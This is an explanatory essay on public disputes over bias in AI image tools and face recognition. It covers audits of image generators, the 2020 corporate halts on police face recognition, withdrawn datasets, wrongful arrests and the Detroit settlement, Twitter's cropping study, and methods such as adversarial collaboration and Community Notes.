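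Newer versions of Stable Diffusion have not steadily produced more varied pictures of people. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of the model to make 8,000 pictures of workers in 20 jobs. A classifier labelled 59% of the people white overall, rising from 57% in the oldest version to 62% in the newest. About 58% of Americans were white and not Hispanic in the 2020 census, so the paper's conclusion that no version is substantially diverse "by any reasonable measure" is too strong. But the pictures were heavily skewed compared with the world's population, and the classifier labelled only 0.7% of the people Indian. The classifier's figures are approximate because the researchers checked its labels by hand for sex but not for race.

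*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examined 3,200 pictures that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 made from four requests, such as "a person" and "someone". Both programs strongly favoured certain kinds of people, but not the same kinds. The viewer may matter too. *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) found in an experiment with 495 people that responses to AI-generated pictures depended on which group the pictures showed.

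The newest audit, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), compares three generators with US census data, using requests that included 50 places, 50 jobs and 50 surnames. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people the most and drew the lightest and most uniform skin tones, the reverse of the complaint against Google in 2024. Because that complaint was about a chatbot with extra tuning and the audit tested an image model, the audit does not show how Google's chatbot now behaves.

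Of the three generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from the census figures overall but produced the widest range of skin tones. Its ranking therefore depends on whether the goal is to match the American population or to show as many skin tones as possible.

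## What did public pressure change, and what has calmed such disputes?

Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people within days of an angry campaign, which suggests that anger works, but psychologists disagree about whether it does in general. In *The Upside of Outrage* (2018), Spring, Cameron and Cikara argued that outrage can bring strangers together to act against an injustice, a benefit that researchers miss when they study single arguments. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that people who read about protesters using extreme tactics felt less in common with them and supported their cause less, although such tactics are also good at attracting attention.

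Both findings concern the public, but a company's managers can dislike their critics and still change a product to end the bad publicity. The actions of companies and institutions are therefore better evidence of what public pressure changed, as long as one also considers other possible causes.

### The halts of June 2020

Three large companies restricted sales of face recognition within four days in June 2020, about two weeks after George Floyd's murder. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter reproduced in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software and opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Two days later Amazon gave a different reason for its pause in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, saying it might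 give Congress time to pass rules. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell face recognition to US police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

| | Promise in June 2020 | Police business affected | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
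| IBM | No general-purpose face recognition | Unclear; existing clients kept their support | Building a matching platform for the UK government |
| Amazon | No police use for a year | At least two police agencies had used Rekognition | Halt in force in May 2026, for face comparison in criminal investigations |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police until a national law | None in the US | Ban in force in June 2026 for US state and local police |

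IBM's promise was the broadest but has lasted least well. Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, reported that in 2023 the company signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office for a platform that will match faces for immigration officials and police. The contract runs until June 2028, according to the notice on Contracts Finder (2023). The platform will search a database for one person's face, and IBM wrote in September 2020 that this kind of system was "most likely to be used for mass surveillance". An IBM spokesman denied any conflict with the pledge, saying the platform cannot take in video and so cannot pick faces out of a crowd. That does distinguish it from live surveillance, but a reader of IBM's 2020 letter to Congress would hardly have expected the company to build a police search system three years later. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused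 IBM of stepping "over the body and memory of George Floyd" to win the contract.

Amazon's halt became indefinite in May 2021 (ACLU, 2021), but it is narrower than it first sounded. The original announcement referred to police use of "facial recognition technology". Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found from archived copies of Amazon's terms that, by 26 June 2020, the halt was limited to criminal investigations. The current AWS terms also restrict it to "police departments" and to the feature that compares faces, with an exception for missing persons. The halt therefore does not cover the feature Raji and Buolamwini tested, which labels faces as male or female.

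The same terms require any law enforcement agency that uses face comparison in criminal investigations to meet conditions such as training its staff and telling the public. Those conditions would be pointless if the halt covered every such agency. In January 2024, a government inventory disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition to review images and videos, though the entry did not mention faces. When Computer Weekly asked whether the halt applied to the FBI, Amazon answered only that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee has claimed in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police, which the company denies.

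Microsoft had no US police customers for face recognition, but it has since added to its rules. In 2022 it began vetting new customers and withdrew features that guess sensitive attributes, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* lists sex and age among the retired features, so the company no longer offers most customers the sex classification that did so badly in Gender Shades. The note also bars police anywhere in the world from using body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in public. It still allows law enforcement or court officials to use face identification when prosecuting a suspect already in custody.

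Campaigners could reasonably claim some credit for the halts. ACLU (2020) pointed to the two years it had spent leading a coalition against Amazon's sales of facial recognition to police, and Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* also credited investors and the audits. But that pressure had not produced a halt before June 2020. The timing suggests that the protests after Floyd's death were the deciding factor, though *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) noted that Amazon did not explain why it acted when it did. The protesters were angry about police violence rather than software, so without the audits and the campaign, the companies might have responded with a donation instead.

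The halts had other possible causes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use* reports that Democrats in Congress had proposed a police reform bill that would limit federal use of face recognition. The companies may have wanted to influence a law they saw coming. The halts also cost them little money. WRAL TechWire carried CNBC's report that face recognition had brought IBM no significant revenue.

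Smith warned that the country would not benefit if responsible companies left the market to firms "not prepared to take a stand", according to Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*. Other companies kept selling to the police, and several of the wrongful arrests described below happened after the halts.

### Two withdrawn image collections

Critics of research datasets had an easier target, because a university can take a dataset offline without losing customers. ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million labelled pictures, helped to start the boom in neural networks. Its labels came from a dictionary-like database of English words and included insulting terms for people. In September 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen launched ImageNet Roulette, an online program that gave each uploaded selfie a label from the dataset, and some Black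 and Asian users received racist labels.

Within days, ImageNet's creators announced that they would remove 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people, along with about 600,000 pictures. Yang, Qinami and colleagues explained in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020) that they considered the removed categories potentially offensive. They also found that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 described something a viewer could see. A photograph can show that someone is playing basketball, for example, but not that they are a philanthropist.

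Public ridicule probably hastened the announcement of the removal but did not start the work. The team said it had been working on the problem for a year, and it had stopped distributing the full collection in January 2019, eight months before the selfie program became popular. The removal had little effect on most existing programs, because researchers usually trained them on a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which described people.

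The evidence that criticism caused a withdrawal is better for Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million thumbnails that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gathered automatically from the internet. In June 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported in *Large Image Datasets* that the collection's labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. After the news site The Register contacted MIT, the creators apologised, permanently took the collection down and asked others to delete their copies. They said it was too large to check by hand and that its images, only 32 pixels wide, were often too small for people to recognise.

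The collection had been online for more than a decade, and the creators' reasons for withdrawing it matched the critics' findings, so the criticism very likely prompted the withdrawal that week. The mood of June 2020 may have made the creators act faster, and losing an old collection mattered little. Two popular sets of pictures drawn from it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, remained in wide use.

### Robert Williams and the slower route

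Lawsuits have produced stricter rules than any company's pledge, but they take years. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, at his home for stealing watches from a shop. A face search had matched a poor security camera image to his driving licence photo. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), he at first wanted only an apology and a change of policy. When that failed, he sued with the ACLU's help, and the case took more than three years to settle.

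ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) explains how such an arrest happens. Police run a search on a poor image, put the person it suggests into a photographic lineup, and treat the witness's choice as confirmation. But the program picked that person from a huge database because he looks like the suspect, so a witness with a hazy memory is likely to choose him too, whether or not he is guilty. The two identifications may therefore rest on the same resemblance and not be independent evidence.

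A warning on the search result does not reliably prevent wrongful arrests. A Detroit policy that took effect in September 2019, quoted by the ACLU of Maryland, stated in capital letters that a result was not a positive identification. Williams's lawsuit alleged that Detroit had no policy when it ran the search in his case, but this one was in force when officers arrested him in January 2020. It was still in force in 2023, when Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant.

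The settlement, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), goes further by controlling what officers do next:

- A search result alone cannot justify a lineup, and a result plus a lineup cannot justify an arrest. Officers need other reliable evidence.
- A witness must see the photographs one at a time, from an officer who does not know which person is the suspect, and without hearing that a face search took place. The lineup cannot include the photograph that the search returned.
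- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each result. Their report must describe any flaws in the image and state how many other photographs of the same person were in the database.

The last requirement is useful because, if the database holds several photographs of a man and the search returned only one, he may resemble the suspect only in that picture.

Detroit also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. The city paid Williams $300,000 without admitting liability, according to White (2024) in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

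The lawsuit clearly produced the terms that a court can enforce, since they exist only because the parties signed them. It may deserve less credit for the other changes. Detroit had already added new checks by 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*, and other wrongful arrests had embarrassed the city in the meantime. Williams most wanted the police to give up the technology, but they did not. The ACLU also still wants a ban, and its lawyer told Metro Times that city councils "from Boston to Minneapolis to San Francisco" had passed one.

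The agreement binds only Detroit. The number of known wrongful arrests nationwide had passed a dozen by June 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Police arrested the man in that report, Dillon, in 2023 largely because of a facial recognition match, although he had told them he was more than 300 miles away when someone tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four small children. She spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. The police deny wrongdoing, CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) reported.

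In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud at a bank he had not visited. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also found the detective not immune from the suit at this stage. Vizcay Osorio alleges that the police department, like Detroit's, already had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

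A dozen cases is a small number compared with all the searches US police have made, but it is a minimum, because a person may never learn that a face search led to their arrest. The problem also seems to extend beyond a few careless officers. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely arrested the top match without investigating first.

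These rules and rulings don't require anyone to settle the argument about bias. Osorio does not have to show that the program makes more mistakes with people like him. Detroit's requirement of other evidence protects anyone the program wrongly matches, whatever the reason, though the bias still affects how many people need that protection.

### Twitter's cropping dispute

The clearest example of a dispute that cooled began on Twitter on 19 September 2020, three months after the dispute there over PULSE. Colin Madland, a white doctoral student in Canada, posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague and noticed that the preview showed only him. Twitter automatically cropped large pictures, using a program that predicted where people would look first. Other users began testing the program. Tony Arcieri, a programmer, made tall pictures with Barack Obama at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell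 at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever of them was on top.

In Twitter's first reply, a spokeswoman said the company had tested the program for bias before releasing it and found none. But she added that the examples showed Twitter had more analysis to do, and promised to publish the work so that others could check it. Dantley Davis, the chief design officer, wrote, "It's 100% our fault." In October he and Parag Agrawal, the chief technology officer, wrote that they should have foreseen the possible harm, even though their tests had still not shown racial bias.

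At that point nobody knew whether there was a general bias. Prabhu, who had helped to expose Tiny Images, ran 92 pairs of faces through Twitter. The preview showed the Black person 52 times and the white person 40 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. Detecting a bias as small as a 54–46 split takes at least 600 pairs.

By May 2021, Rumman Chowdhury, who had argued with Pedro Domingos about ethics reviews, had joined Twitter to lead its ethics team. That month the company published a proper study, *Image Cropping on Twitter*, in which Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra combined photographs of celebrities in pairs and recorded which person the program chose. The table shows how far its choices departed from an even split.

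| Pair | Departure from an even split | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 8% | Women |
| White and Black people | 4% | White people |
| White and Black women | 7% | White women |
| White and Black men | 2% | White men |

The users had been right that the program favoured white faces, but it did so far less consistently than the pictures of McConnell suggested. The researchers explained that a slight preference could look blatant because the program scored each point in a picture and cropped around the highest one. If one face scored 0.81 and the other 0.80, the program cropped out the second. PULSE had exaggerated a skew in a similar way.

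The researchers recommended removing the automatic crop rather than trying to equalise its scores, because even a program with equal error rates would take the choice away from the person posting the picture. Chowdhury wrote that how to crop an image was "a decision best made by people". Earlier that month, Twitter had already begun showing ordinary photographs whole on phones.

In July 2021 the company released the program's code and offered prizes of up to $3,500 to outsiders who found further harms. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, generated artificial faces and altered them until the program scored them higher. The changes tended to make the faces younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more feminine. Other entrants found that the program favoured light-skinned emoji over darker ones and Latin script over Arabic. None of these findings seems to have restarted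 the dispute.

Press coverage could be blunt. Gupta, Ganapini and Sweidan (2021) list a news story headed "Twitter's Photo Crop Algorithm Favors White Faces and Women". But Twitter had already admitted this bias, so critics had little left to expose. The complaint probably led to the study, since the company promised it in direct response. It is less certain that the complaint ended cropping, because photographers had their own reasons to dislike automatic crops, and showing whole pictures may have made a better product.

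PULSE's developers had also accepted the fault and published figures, and they did not complain about anyone's tone. Their reply did not calm the wider dispute, because by then people were arguing about LeCun, who had not built the program. Twitter had no such outsider defending it, and its own executives responded to critics. It could also remove the faulty feature, which gave users what they wanted before anyone had established the cause. PULSE's developers could add a warning to their paper, but they could not withdraw a method that others had already copied.

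However, the dispute over Gemini did not calm down when Google admitted the fault and switched off the feature. There are too few cases to tell which part of Twitter's response mattered most. That response also depended on who ran the company. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the ethics team lost their jobs within weeks.

### Studies designed by both sides

Twitter investigated itself, so critics had to trust its choice of test. In an adversarial collaboration, by contrast, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this method and used it to settle a dispute of his own. He had found in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once people earned about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. With Barbara Mellers as referee, the two reanalysed the data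 and reported in *Income and Emotional Well-being* (2023) that each had been partly right, because happiness kept rising for most people but levelled off above about $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth.

The method has also worked in a more heated dispute, over sexism in science. Ceci, Kahn and Williams, who had disagreed on the subject, reviewed the evidence together in *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* (2023) and reached conclusions that fully supported neither side. They agreed that women seeking or holding tenure-track jobs were at a disadvantage in teaching ratings and salaries, did as well as men in grants, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, and had an advantage in hiring.

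A joint study can also fail to calm a dispute. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on experiments with 256 people, and the results, first presented in 2023, contradicted parts of both theories. That September, 124 researchers signed a letter calling one of the theories pseudoscience, partly in protest at how the news media had covered the results. These examples cannot show how much joint studies reduce hostility, because people who agree to work with an opponent are probably less hostile to begin with.

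A joint study of this kind would have suited Amazon's dispute with Raji and Buolamwini. The two sides could have agreed in advance which feature and version to test, what threshold to set, and whose photographs to use. These were most of the points they later argued about. But a joint study could not have settled whether police should use the program at all.

### Notes that both sides must approve

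Twitter, now X, also developed a way to reward agreement between opponents. Under Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A simple majority vote would let the larger side win, so the program tries to explain each rating by

predicted rating = *μ* + *a* + *b* + *f* × *g*

where *μ* is the average rating, *a* is how generous the rater is, *f* is the rater's viewpoint and *g* is the note's slant. The remaining term, *b*, is how helpful people find the note beyond what their viewpoints explain. If only people on one side like a note, the program attributes its success to *f* × *g*, and *b* stays low. The note appears to everyone only if *b* reaches about 0.4, which usually requires approval from people who tend to disagree.

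Community Notes slow the spread of misleading posts, though most proposed notes never appear. *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) covers about 40,000 posts. Once a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than expected. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only about 12% and 13%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

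Slowing a false claim does not necessarily calm people down. Chuai and colleagues found in *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts on Social Media* (2024) that replies to a post expressed 16% more moral outrage after a fact-checking note appeared. Readers who learn that a post misled them may get angry with its author. Reordering feeds to hide hostile posts made users slightly warmer towards their opponents, so it may calm disputes better.

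In a dispute over face recognition, a note could help by adding the missing error rate to a claim of 99% accuracy, and people on both sides might approve it. They would be much less likely to agree on a note about whether the police were indifferent to Black people.

### Who benefits from calm?

Martin Luther King Jr. complained in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) about white moderates who preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to justice. If the argument over how police use face recognition dies down, people at risk of a false match may lose their best chance of a change, while those content with the current use lose nothing.

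Some experimental evidence supports this worry. For *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), Saguy, Tausch and colleagues put students into two groups and let one group divide extra course credits between both. Before the division, some students talked about what the groups had in common, and others about their differences. Talking about common ground made the two groups like each other more and led the powerless group to expect a fair share, but the powerful group still kept most of the credits. The researchers also found that Arab citizens of Israel who had more positive contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer and to support social change less. The second result is only a correlation, and neither study concerned technology.

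Requiring approval from both sides has a similar weakness. If a minority suffers a harm that the majority does not notice, a true note about it may never get enough majority support to appear. Joint studies protect critics better, because neither side can veto the result once both have agreed on the test.

Twitter began its investigation while critics were still complaining, so they did not have to choose between keeping the dispute calm and getting change. Williams asked Detroit for an apology and better rules before he sued, but the city signed its current rules only after three years of litigation.
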